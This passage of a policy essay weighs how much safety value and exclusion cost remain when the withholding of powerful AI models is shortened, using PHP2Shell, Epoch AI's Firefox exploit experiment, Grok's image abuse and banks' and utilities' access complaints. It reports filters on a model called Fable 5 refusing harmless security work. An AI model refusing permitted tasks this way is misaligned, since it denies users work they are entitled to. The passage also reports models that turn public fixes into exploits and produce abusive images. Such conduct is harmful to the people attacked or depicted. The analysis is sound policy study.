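A patch also does little against an attacker who is already inside. Volt Typhoon typically got in through a flaw in a device such as a firewall and then used valid passwords to stay, so closing the flaw a year later would not have removed the group. The useful work for such victims during a lag is searching the network for intruders and changing stolen passwords, and a count of repaired flaws does not include that work.

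Biological misuse is harder to defend against. If a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, no software update would protect the public. Western regulators approved the first Covid vaccines in 2020, almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and the vaccine developers knew which virus they were fighting. During a lag, defenders have to guess which pathogen an attacker will choose. They can improve disease surveillance, stockpile protective equipment and tighten checks on synthetic DNA orders, but 13 weeks is a short time for any of these.

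R(L) is therefore probably close to zero for a lag of a few months, which leaves N × F(L). N may also be tiny, because few people both want to cause an epidemic and have the laboratory skills to try. The product is then best treated as the expected number of attackers stopped, and even a value well below one could matter a great deal, given how many people one attack might kill. But these few people are unlikely to act on impulse, since laboratory work takes months or years. Even a 52-week lag would mostly postpone an attempt by a group as persistent as Aum Shinrikyo, so a rival who cuts the lag to 13 weeks removes little protection. To stop such a group, a developer would need a lag of several years, or enough time for defenders to build protection that works against many pathogens at once.

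## What if most of the harm comes in the first weeks?

Someone who worries more about a rush of hasty attackers than about a few patient ones may expect even a short delay to prevent a lot of harm. If most of the harm comes in the first weeks, it seems that the developer only has to get the world past those weeks. Whether this works depends on what starts the rush:

- A *release burst* starts when attackers first get a capability, whoever supplies it.
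- A *disclosure burst* starts when someone makes a particular flaw public, often by publishing the repair.
- A *dated harm* belongs to a day on the calendar, such as an election.

### What a shorter lag does to each kind of harm

Suppose attackers would do 100 units of harm in the first six weeks after getting a model and almost none afterwards. A delay of any length only postpones this harm unless defenders make repairs in the meantime. If their first repairs are the most valuable, a 13-week delay can provide about 80 percent of the benefit of a 52-week delay, as in the earlier example of preparation with diminishing returns.

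With disclosure bursts, the benefit of withholding a model depends on how many fixes come out while attackers still lack it. A better model helps attackers turn a published fix into an attack sooner. Suppose defenders publish one fix a week from week 10, and attackers need four weeks to build an attack from a fix with the old model but can do it immediately with the new one. Withholding the new model then gives users up to four weeks to install each fix before attackers can exploit the flaw. With a 52-week lag before attackers get the new model, the first 39 fixes get four weeks each and the last three get three, two and one, for a total of 162 weeks. With a 13-week lag, only three fixes come out in time, and they get six weeks in total, which is less than 4 percent of the benefit of the longer lag.

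This figure depends heavily on when defenders publish the fixes. If they had only one important fix and published it in week 8, it would have its four quiet weeks under either lag.

When a harm is tied to a date, a lag comes closer to preventing all of it or none of it. A tool for faking a candidate's voice does most damage just before a vote, when there is little time to expose the fake. A 13-week lag protects a vote in week 3 as well as a 52-week lag would, but it doesn't protect a vote in week 20 at all. Forgers will have the tool by the next election, but they would have had it then anyway, so a lag that lasts past the first election prevents the harm to it rather than postponing it. Holiday weekends, which the ransomware group Clop used for its MOVEit thefts, are a weaker example, because an attacker who misses one can wait for the next.

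| Kind of harm | Safety value left when the lag falls from 52 weeks to 13 |
|---|---|
| Release burst, no preparation | There was none to begin with |
| Release burst, preparation with diminishing returns | About 80% |
| Disclosure bursts, one fix a week from week 10 | About 4% |
| Dated harm in week 3 | 100% |
| Dated harm in week 20 | 0% |

If people without access lose the same amount every week, 25 percent of the exclusion cost is left in every row. But their losses can also be concentrated in certain weeks. A firm that wants the model mainly to deal with each new fix as it comes out will go without it 42 times during the long lag and 3 times during the short one. About 7 percent of its loss is left, close to the 4 percent left of the benefit. A newspaper might need the voice tool before the vote in week 3 to learn how to spot fakes. Its loss, like the benefit, is total if the lag is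 longer than three weeks and zero if it is shorter. Costs and benefits can therefore shrink equally, or nearly so, when the same event determines the timing of both.

### PHP2Shell, hour by hour

A large burst of disclosures came in October 2026. About 70 percent of websites use PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. In August, researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz found two flaws in PHP that could let a stranger take over a server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. The computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan writes that Calif used OpenAI's models as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative, while Wiz, which belongs to Google, used in-house models.

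Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains the underlying mistake. When PHP runs out of memory, it jumps to its clean-up routine, even if it was halfway through building a piece of data. The routine then treats the half-built data as complete, and an attacker who controls its contents can run commands on the server. PHP's maintainers had known about the problem for two years without seeing it as urgent. Researchers had raised the possibility of such attacks as early as 2004, but nobody had made one work. So people had long known that something was wrong without this causing a burst of attacks.

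The next table gives the main events. Most of its times come from *PHP2Shell* by Fastly, a company that filters web traffic. *PHP2Shell* combines the PHP Foundation's account with Fastly's records.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers circulate online without technical details |
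| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces that a fix will come out at 14:00 the next day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working, and copies spread after it deletes the original |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scan by a tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software supplier Chainguard publishes repaired versions, more than six hours early |
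| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

PHP gave about 18 hours' notice so that website owners could prepare to install the fix quickly, but attackers got the same notice. The video showed them that an attack was possible, and Chainguard's early release let them compare the repaired code with the old code. The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure* reports counts from Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare. Cloudflare detected thousands of attempts in the 10 hours before the public announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by late on 21 October.

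Defenders used AI to find an old flaw before most attackers knew about it, which is what a head start is meant to let them do. They then had to tell everyone, and that started this clock. Hindustan Times states the general rule that fixing a problem "sets a timer for its exploitation". The rule applies whether or not AI capabilities are withheld. Tom's Hardware reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model at the time, found the flaws. If OpenAI had given everyone its least restricted models, somebody would still have had to publish the fix. Withholding can only affect how well equipped attackers are when the fix is published.

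In this case the fix came too late to affect attackers who were willing to use GLM-5.3, which they had been able to download since about 28 August, 54 days earlier. If the lag after Mythos Preview had been seven months, the fix would have come out about two weeks before these attackers caught up. Shortening the lag to less than five months therefore eliminated this benefit, although it leaves most of the benefit in a model where defenders publish their repairs early.

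Confidentiality may also have failed before the disclosure. Someone attacked Amazon's decoy on 17 October, and Amazon doesn't know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. The attacker may have seen leaked information or found the flaws independently, as Calif and Wiz apparently had. If the attacker found them independently, keeping the flaws secret for longer would have been dangerous too.

### Millions of attempts and few known break-ins

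Prince's figures count attempts, and some of those may have come from people checking their own exposure or doing research. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools with PHP2Shell in the name, sent from roughly 3,200 addresses by midday on 22 October. About a third of this traffic was labelled as defensive, for example as an "authorized exposure check". Attackers can use false labels, so the true share is uncertain. Still, treating every request as an attack would overstate the number of attackers.

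Most of the early attempts seem to have failed. A common protection puts a program's code in a different part of memory each time it runs, so an attacker has to work out where it is. In TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security says most of the attack programs in circulation, many written with AI, didn't work reliably on real systems. He expects them to improve.

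Attackers soon used the method. On 24 October a researcher at Perplexity saw them run commands 35 times on three of his decoy servers, as Clubic's *PHP2Shell* reported. He had set the servers up to be easy targets, so the attacks proved that the method could work but not how often it would work elsewhere. Two days later CISA added both flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

The security company Dream then described successful attacks on real systems. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026), Chinese attackers started on 23 October and took over 25 servers, some allegedly belonging to organisations linked to the US government. They combined a PHP flaw with a Linux flaw that had been public since May, and broke into Palo Alto Networks firewalls running outdated software. The company's early access to Mythos Preview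 didn't protect customers who hadn't installed newer software.

In another case, Palo Alto's own researchers said that someone had used the flaws to break into a European government, but they later withdrew the claim because they couldn't confirm how the attacker got in.

By mid-November, about three weeks after the fix, there had been millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. The security consultant Daniel Card told ITPro that he had seen no sign of mass exploitation, but that nobody can see the whole internet and earlier break-ins may still come to light. Shutdowns also did harm, because people lost access to services whether or not anyone would have attacked them. Dutch government services, London's Metropolitan Police and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution, and the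 Japanese bank Mitsubishi UFJ suspended some of its internet services.

A few quiet days can give many owners time to install a fix. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports a count by Censys, a company that scans the internet, from almost a week after the disclosure. Of the PHP services that revealed their version, 11.2 million had the fix and 32.5 million did not. Owners upgraded roughly 4.3 million services on 22 October and about the same number on 23 October, which together made up about three quarters of all the upgrades in the count. Upgrades fell sharply after that.

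If users generally install fixes this way, the first quiet days after a fix are worth far more than the later ones. In the example with one fix a week, one quiet week would be worth nearly as much as four. The three fixes that come out during the 13-week lag would get almost the full benefit, and the share left would rise from 4 percent to about 7 percent.

A longer lag would not have helped most of the remaining 32.5 million services much. Most servers were still running PHP 7.4, which had received its last official update four years earlier and got no official fix. Volunteers made some fixes for old versions, and Censys may count a server with one of these as vulnerable because its version number stays the same. But owners who had gone four years without replacing their software probably would not have replaced it if an AI model had been delayed a few more months.

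### How much of "Black October" was new harm?

Several other incidents occurred around the same time as the PHP flaws, and people in the security industry began to call the month "Black October". GitLab, which makes a tool for software developers, fixed a flaw that had the highest possible severity score and affected 12 years of releases. Oracle fixed a serious flaw in Java. The Indian company eMudhra had issued security keys with a few digits instead of 116, which could have let attackers impersonate legitimate websites. A week earlier, Microsoft had fixed a record 1,413 flaws, including one in Windows that attackers were already using (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*).

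Most of these were discoveries or repairs. LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting to AI models, is an exception because someone tampered with a version of it, although others quarantined that version within hours. Daily Dot (2026) points out that the incidents people grouped under the label differ in kind, scale and date, and that a rise in disclosed flaws doesn't mean that successful attacks have risen at the same rate. In one case on the list, attackers altered files on a backup program's update servers between April and July. The public learned about the attack in October, but it had ended before GLM-5.3 came out.

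Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote on 22 October that things would get much worse before they got better, and that security teams needed to hold on for about 18 months. Sundararajan warns that AI companies may profit from such fears by selling protection. But if Clinton is right, each new fix would start its own burst of harm, and together the bursts would look like a long period of fairly steady trouble, so the harm would not come mainly in the first weeks after any single event. A lag of a few months would cover only part of that period.

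### Did GLM-5.3 cause a release burst?

If releasing a model's weights causes a burst of harm in the first weeks, we would expect one after GLM-5.3's weights were published at the end of August. By Anthropic's account, anyone could then download a model about as good as Mythos Preview at building attacks. A little over a month later, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also said that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He thought a leak would have caused more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

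On 30 October, after that month's disclosures, Lambert (2026) partly revised this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it, since he isn't a security expert. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability, but still objected to those who had predicted disaster.

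The October disclosures are weak evidence against his original claim. Defenders found the PHP flaws using models from OpenAI and Google, so GLM-5.3's release did not cause the rush that followed. The flaws would have become public in October even if Z.ai had never published the weights, though fewer attackers might have been able to exploit them.

Lambert's argument is weakest where it reasons from August back to April. A quiet September shows at most that the world could cope with such a model after defenders had used a similar one for almost five months. If their repairs made September quiet, an April leak could have been much worse. But the known patches for open-source software covered only a small share of the flaws Anthropic had reported, so repairs can't fully explain the quiet. GLM-5.3 may also be worse than Mythos Preview at long attacks, as Barry's ranking suggests. And a month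 may be too short for attackers to adopt a new model and for victims to notice the attacks.

If Lambert is right about April, withholding Mythos Preview had little safety value at any lag, so it would matter little whether a shorter lag left 80 percent of that value or 4 percent. The answer would then depend on the excluded defenders' losses, unless those were small too.

### Epoch AI and the patch gap

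Even without a burst in September, GLM-5.3 may have made every later disclosure more dangerous. Epoch AI tested this on the *patch gap*, the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines. Browsers such as Firefox are open source, so anyone can read a fix in the code before the updated browser comes out. For *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack.

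It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case it built a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and attacking each version cost about $1,000 in computing. Neither Z.ai nor any other provider of the model refused a request. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but said that their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's.

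Firefox now updates every week. If developers publish fixes evenly over the week and each one goes into the next update, an attacker who needs two days will finish before the update for about 71 percent of the fixes, and one who needs 12 hours will finish in time for about 93 percent. Fixes that first go through a test version leave attackers more time. Even the two-day attacker is far faster than Landolt and colleagues assumed.

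The repairs Mozilla made to Firefox with Mythos Preview during the head start left at least one flaw that GLM-5.3 could use. Its attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw revealed by a published fix with another that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it, which should make later attacks of this kind harder.

The experiment has limits. The researchers attacked copies of Firefox in an offline environment, so their successes don't count as real break-ins. They spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including the cost of building that environment, and about as much on Google Chrome, which they failed to break into. An amateur who downloaded GLM-5.3 in August would not have found it easy to break into Firefox, which may be one reason why September was quiet. Lambert adds that after finding the flaw, an attacker must still get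 people to visit the page. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

They recommend shipping fixes faster and keeping them private until they are ready to install. Both measures reduce the harm from a disclosure burst without anyone withholding a model. If browser makers closed the patch gap completely, a longer lag would no longer add protection against this kind of attack, though it could still delay attackers who find flaws on their own.

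### Grok and the pictures on X

A clearer release burst happened outside computer security. At the end of December 2025, X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, made it easy for users to have the chatbot Grok edit pictures other people had posted. Within days users were making large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women, and some of children. In January xAI limited image editing on X to paying subscribers, and then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

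Because xAI stepped in, we can't tell how quickly the rush would have faded on its own. Holding the feature back for 13 weeks and then releasing it unchanged would probably have delayed the rush until spring, since the people in the photos had no equivalent of a software patch to install. Holding it back until the filters worked could have prevented much of the harm. The useful preparation was the developer's work on those filters, which a rival's progress would not have slowed.

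Grok let people remove clothes from photos without special software, and it could post the result where the victim and thousands of others would see it. Programs that remove clothes from photos had existed for years, but they were not equivalent for people who would never have looked for a separate program. Measuring the lag by capability alone would therefore have misled xAI into thinking that withholding Grok's version would prevent nothing.

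## Which losses to excluded users cannot be made good later?

Someone who has to wait 13 weeks for an AI model may lose very little or all of the benefit they wanted from it, depending on what they can still do once they get access.

*Delayed work* keeps most of its value. A company that wants to clean up old code goes 13 weeks without the improvement and then catches up. The loss from an *expired need* is permanent. If a company has to decide by week 5 whether to buy a competitor, checking the competitor's software in week 13 is too late to affect the decision. A *compounding lead* is harder to classify. A security firm with early access finds more flaws, wins customers, and uses the money and experience to win more. A rival that later gets the same model may stop falling behind, but it still has to make up the gap.

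### How much of the loss is left after 13 weeks?

Let G(L) be the share of needs, weighted by value, whose deadlines fall before a lag of length L ends. If all the needs together are worth W, excluded users lose W × G(L) to missed deadlines.

Suppose excluded users have 100 equally valuable needs on the first day, of which 50 expire within 6 weeks, 20 expire at 26 weeks and 30 never expire. With a 52-week lag in access, 70 of these needs expire before users can meet them. With a 13-week lag, 50 do, so cutting the lag by three quarters still leaves 71 percent of the loss.

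An even shorter lag would reduce the loss further. If the first 50 deadlines are spread evenly over the six weeks and a suitable rival model arrives after 16 days, as GPT-5.5 did, the loss falls to 19 deadlines.

G(L) has the same form as F(L), the share of attackers who give up before the lag ends. If the benefit came only from attackers giving up and the cost only from missed deadlines, the two would shrink equally only if users' deadlines were distributed like attackers' patience, and there is no obvious reason why they should be. In the earlier example, cutting the lag to 13 weeks left 43 percent of the benefit against hasty attackers and 14 percent against slower ones. Here it leaves 71 percent of the cost, a larger share than either, so the shorter lag weakens the case for withholding against both groups.

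The 71 percent figure depends on all the needs existing at the start. Suppose instead that one new need arises every week and lasts six weeks. Users miss only the needs that expire before they get access, which is 46 with the long lag and 7 with the short one. The table uses invented numbers to compare this loss with the other kinds.

| Kind of loss | 52-week lag | 13-week lag | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
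| Delayed work that costs 1 unit a week | 52 | 13 | 25% |
| 100 needs on the first day, half of them urgent | 70 | 50 | 71% |
| One new need a week, each lasting six weeks | 46 | 7 | 15% |
| A rival's lead that grows by 2 percent a week | 180% | 29% | 16% |

Urgent needs therefore make the loss hard to reduce only if many of them arise early. The last row shows the rival's lead on the day the excluded firm gets access. If the rival wins a five-year contract because it had the model first, the excluded firm loses as much after 13 weeks as after 52, so the contract is better treated as an expired need.

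Announcing a powerful model may itself create many early needs. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) quotes Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official, as saying in May that requests about Mythos were coming from boards and chief executives rather than heads of security. A board that asks in May how exposed its company is probably wants an answer before October.

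### What excluded users lost in 2026

To show a loss, excluded users have to identify something they would have done with the model that they couldn't do without it. Most public complaints from 2026 don't include such an example, but one open-source project comes close to providing one.

Anthropic meant to help open-source maintainers early on. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, it gave $2.5 million to two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Alpha-Omega also offered some maintainers access to Mythos Preview. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes that he signed a contract for access and then waited for weeks because of an unexplained hiccup. Someone with access eventually scanned curl for him, and the results came on 6 May, 29 days after the announcement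 of Mythos Preview.

The scan described about 20 bugs, besides the one low-severity flaw that Stenberg's team confirmed. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, probably including a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than those tools, though he noted that they had easier bugs to find because they went first. Going without the model for about a month seems to have done curl very little harm beyond delaying the work.

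Few projects check their code as thoroughly as curl does, and a neglected project would contain more flaws for Mythos to find. But Stenberg thinks such a project would also find a huge number with any modern AI tool. Its loss might therefore still be modest, because excluded users lose only the difference between the withheld model and the best one they can get.

Utilities had a more urgent complaint. Four people told Nextgov/FCW anonymously that companies dealing in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines, were frustrated. In April, the US government had warned that hackers backed by Iran were disrupting such systems, including equipment made by Rockwell Automation. Anthropic extended access to the utilities' sector in June, after eight weeks, which was too late if Mythos Preview could have helped a utility block those attacks. But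 the article doesn't identify an attack that the model would have stopped, so it is good evidence that utilities wanted access but weak evidence that the wait harmed them.

Hospitals were mostly worried about attackers getting a model like Mythos. Awesome Capital's *Anthropic's Mythos has hospitals on edge* (2026), a repost of an article from Becker's Hospital Review, warns hospital executives about slow patching and software that no longer gets updates. It cites Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks, who said organisations had three to five months before AI-driven attacks became normal. A hospital that shares these fears might want developers to withhold such a model for longer. The article describes no loss that a hospital suffered because it lacked access.

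European banks could at least say what they were missing. Without the model, banks could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying", said Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, in *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (Canepa, 2026). The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises 111 large banks, most of them outside Glasswing. ECB supervisor Frank Elderson called this lack of access unfortunate, according to Yellow's *ECB Summons 111 Eurozone Banks Over Claude Mythos Cyber Risks*.

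The banks lost the chance to run this test, but nobody could know beforehand how useful the test would be. A bank that got access later could find out by looking for flaws and checking which ones attackers had already used.

The banks also had a deadline, because in July the ECB gave them four months to plan their defences against AI-enabled attacks, as Canepa reported in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. The plans were due by 31 October, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). GLM-5.3's weights came out about nine weeks before that date, but with a seven-month lag they would have come out a week after it. The shorter lag therefore helped any bank willing to use a Chinese model for its plan. Missing the test would have made a bank's plan less well informed, but the bank could still have written one.

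Governments complained about dependence as well as delay. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. ENISA got in, but lost access in June because of the US order against foreign nationals. The American companies Dragos and Cisco kept theirs, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). CEPS objects that the EU had to ask a private American company for permission to look at a threat to its own infrastructure. Later access to Mythos doesn't solve that problem, because ENISA could lose it again. An open-weight model solves more of it, because ENISA can keep using a copy it has downloaded.

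Security researchers had a different complaint about Fable 5, the public model with filters. The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* (2026) describes refusals of harmless tasks such as reading a blog or reviewing code. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after the suspension, it conceded that a new filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The earlier figure of over 95 percent of sessions without a switch to the weaker model is an average over all users, so it is weak evidence about people who work on security all day.

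The weaker model is Claude Opus 4.8, according to a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, so these users lose only the difference between the two models. They also see when the switch happens and can try another tool. Anthropic at first hid similar restrictions on research into advanced language models. It apologised after researchers objected (Fortune, 2026). A researcher who doesn't know about a restriction can't look for a substitute, and may miss a deadline that another model could have helped them meet.

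The best evidence of losses to biologists is Anthropic's statement in June that it intended to give life scientists Mythos-class models without these safeguards, to speed up biomedical research and drug discovery (*Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity*, 2026). This suggests that the safeguards were holding back some useful work, but doesn't show how much. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which it described as better at biology, it still limited access to a small set of vetted organisations (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

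Ee and Kraprayoon, who support restricting access for a time, accept that doing so can delay lifesaving innovations. A biologist can still run an experiment 13 weeks late, but if a new drug arrives 13 weeks late as a result, it cannot help a patient who dies in week 10. If about the same number of patients die each week, and the drug is late by the full length of the lag, then a 13-week lag causes a quarter of the loss that a one-year lag would.

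### Why an excluded defender counts on both sides

Excluding a defender raises the exclusion cost, C(L), and lowers the safety value, B(L), because without the model the defender repairs less before attackers catch up.

Suppose 100 suppliers of hospital software would each suffer 10 units of harm if attackers got the model before they had prepared, and 2 units if they had prepared. If the developer releases the model immediately, none has time to prepare. If the developer withholds it from the public but lets 20 suppliers use it to prepare, withholding prevents 160 units of harm. The other 80 suppliers lose one unit each through delayed work and missed deadlines. If the developer gives 60 suppliers access, withholding prevents 480 units of harm and the excluded suppliers lose 40. The harm prevented rises from twice the losses to 12 times, though the delay is equally long in both cases.

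We could easily count some of this harm twice. If attackers break into an excluded supplier after the lag, the damage already lowers B, because withholding failed to prevent it, so C should include only the supplier's other losses, such as wasted staff time. A break-in with older tools during the lag can weaken the case for withholding more. If the supplier would have found the flaw with the new model, withholding caused the harm, and we should subtract it from B.

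Letting in more suppliers changes B and C, but not necessarily the fraction of each that remains when the lag shrinks. If the 40 new members prepare as fast as the first 20, B triples at every lag. But each new member's employees could misuse the model, or a thief could take over its account, so a ratio of 12 is too high.

### Could exceptions meet the urgent needs?

A developer could withhold the model from the public and still make exceptions for people who can't wait. Exceptions could greatly reduce the loss from expired needs, but they take time to approve.

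If an exception takes two weeks in the example of the 100 needs, about 17 of the first 50 needs expire before then. Exceptions come in time for all the others that have a deadline. The loss drops to about 17 with either lag, from 70 with the 52-week lag and from 50 with the 13-week lag, so shortening the lag no longer reduces it.

Two weeks is also Anthropic's target for processing Red Team applications, though the company has struggled to meet it. The staff who investigated the break-in at Hugging Face needed help much sooner.

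The developer may not be free to make exceptions either. In April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of about 120, but the White House objected on security grounds. Some officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them all without hindering the government's use. ПРАЙМ's *Белый дом выступил против расширения доступа к Mythos, пишут СМИ* (2026) relays this from the Wall Street Journal.

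### Lessons from unapproved medicines

Doctors in the United States can ask for a drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet approved, through what is called expanded access or compassionate use. FDA's *Expanded Access* says the patient must have a serious or immediately life-threatening condition, no comparable treatment and no way to join a clinical trial. The possible benefit must justify the risk, and the treatment must not interfere with trials of the drug. The rules take deadlines into account, because a condition counts as immediately life-threatening if death is reasonably likely within months, or if the patient is likely to die early without prompt treatment.

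The FDA decides quickly. GAO's *Investigational New Drugs* (2017), an audit for the US Congress, reports that the FDA took a median of less than a day to decide emergency requests from the fiscal years 2012 to 2015. For other single-patient requests that it allowed, the median was 3 days at its centre for drugs and 19 days at its centre for biological products such as vaccines. If the FDA doesn't respond within 30 days, treatment can usually go ahead. In an emergency, a doctor can get permission by phone and send the paperwork up to 15 working days later.

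The FDA allowed 5,697 of the 5,753 requests in GAO's audit, or 99 percent. In 2023 it allowed new applications for single patients at about the same rate, 2,261 of 2,288, according to FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*. The system can also grow fast. Emergency requests for biological products rose from 141 in 2019 to 6,292 in 2020, the first year of the Covid pandemic, and the FDA allowed all but seven.

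However, these figures leave out refusals by drug companies, which have to agree before the FDA considers a request. GAO found that little is known about how often they refuse. One company, Janssen, had an outside committee advise it on requests for a cancer drug in the second half of 2015. The committee supported 60 of 76, or 79 percent, and Janssen approved all 60. Other companies can refuse without giving a reason, as *An analysis of common ethical justifications for compassionate use programs* points out. In *Oncologists’ reflections on patient rights and access to compassionate use drugs*, some cancer doctors said that companies or review boards had turned down their requests, or that patients had died before they could get the drug.

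### Where the comparison fails

A patient who takes an unapproved drug gets the possible benefit, bears most of the risk and can consent to that risk. The patient can't use the dose to attack other people. But if a hospital gets a model that can build attacks, a dishonest employee or a thief could use it against strangers, so much of the risk falls on them. The FDA can therefore safely approve almost everyone who qualifies, but an AI developer can't. If one request in 500 came from an attacker and the developer approved 5,697 requests without detecting the attackers, it would give access to about 11 of them, each able to attack many targets.

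Attackers would also have a reason to invent emergencies. A doctor who has examined the patient can vouch for the diagnosis, but a developer can't easily check within an hour whether intruders are in a company's network. Any intruders who are there may be able to take over the account the developer has just approved.

A developer can reduce these risks by having trusted people run the model for the applicant. Stenberg got his scan this way, without using Mythos Preview himself, and said the difference wasn't that important to him. This works well for public code like curl's, but a bank may not want to show its private code to an outsider. It also requires enough trusted people with time to help, and in a live break-in they would have to start within hours.

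## Is a shorter exclusion a smaller unfairness?

A bank that gets a withheld model in July can still run most of the scans it wanted to run in April, but its competitor will still have had the model first. The costs and benefits of withholding shrink equally only if this unfairness falls as fast as the safety value. If withholding prevents a steady amount of misuse each week, cutting the lag from 52 weeks to 13 leaves 25 percent of the safety value, so the unfairness would also have to fall to 25 percent. Philosophers who write about equality disagree about whether a shorter exclusion is proportionally less unfair.

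### Can a later advantage make up for the exclusion?

Most egalitarians compare whole lives. On this view, two people can be equal if their lifetime totals match, even if they never have the same amount at the same time. Cass (2023) explains in *Relational and Distributive Equality* that the main argument for this view is about responsibility. If one person works harder than another and later has more, that isn't unjust, but we can see why only by looking at a long period. A security firm that has spent ten years building trustworthy procedures may likewise deserve access to a dangerous model sooner than a firm that hasn't.

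A 52-week exclusion covers 2.5 percent of a 40-year career, and a 13-week one covers about 0.6 percent. If the excluded people aren't compensated, shortening the lag from 52 weeks to 13 leaves a quarter of the unfairness. But suppose the developer lets them use its next model 13 weeks before everyone else. That makes up for only a quarter of the longer exclusion but all of the shorter one, so no unfairness is left with the shorter lag.

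In 2026 the advantages mostly went to the same organisations. Glasswing members had Mythos Preview first, and in June they also got Mythos 5, while the public got a version with filters. Repeated advantages add up over a lifetime instead of cancelling out. The launch partners also included some of the richest companies in the world, so anyone who compares lifetime totals has a reason to prefer that a poorly funded water utility go first.

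The usual objection is an example that Cass takes from the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure. Two castes in a feudal society take turns dominating each other, swapping places every twenty years, so their lifetimes come out equal. Most people would still object to what happens in any given year. In a second example, Cass scores how far someone can run their own life on a scale from 0 to 5. A life that scores 2 in one half and 3 in the other has the same total as one that scores 5 and then 0, yet the good half of the second life doesn't seem to make up for the half without any autonomy. This second example has little force against withholding, because an excluded company still has older tools, so its score drops without reaching zero.

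### Adding up the inequality week by week

Another approach is to measure how unequal people are at each time and add up the results. Dennis McKerlie, in *Equality and Time* (1989), calls this the "simultaneous segments view". On this view, a later advantage doesn't make up for an earlier disadvantage. If a firm waits 13 weeks for one model and then gets the next one 13 weeks before its competitor, comparing lifetimes gives no inequality, but adding up the segments gives 26 weeks of it.

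If the gap between partners and outsiders is the same every week, the total gap is proportional to the lag, so cutting the lag from 52 weeks to 13 leaves 25 percent of it. This account of unfairness fits equal shrinkage best, at least if the benefit of withholding is also steady. But the gap may be widest at the start. For ordinary code review, it narrowed after 16 days, when GPT-5.5 came out. As an invented example, suppose the gap is 10 units a week for the first four weeks and 2 units a week after that. The total is then 136 units over 52 weeks and 58 over 13, so 43 percent is left.

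The result also depends on how long each segment is. If we compare people's totals for a whole year, the firm that waited 13 weeks and then led for 13 weeks in the same year suffered no inequality. Cass notes that it is hard to choose a period that isn't arbitrary, which is one reason many philosophers compare whole lives instead. Others think examples like the castes persuade us because of something besides the inequality itself. With the castes, the obvious candidate is domination.

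### Exclusion as an insult

Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, treats domination as the central concern. For her, equality is a relationship between people, and what each person has matters mainly for its effect on that relationship. Two people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions to the other by principles the other can accept. Anderson argues that citizens should have access to the social conditions of their freedom "at all times", and that private satisfactions can't make up for public oppression. So if a developer treats an applicant as an inferior, giving them an early place in the next queue doesn't repair the wrong. If the insult is complete on the first day, shortening the lag doesn't reduce it, however large the cut.

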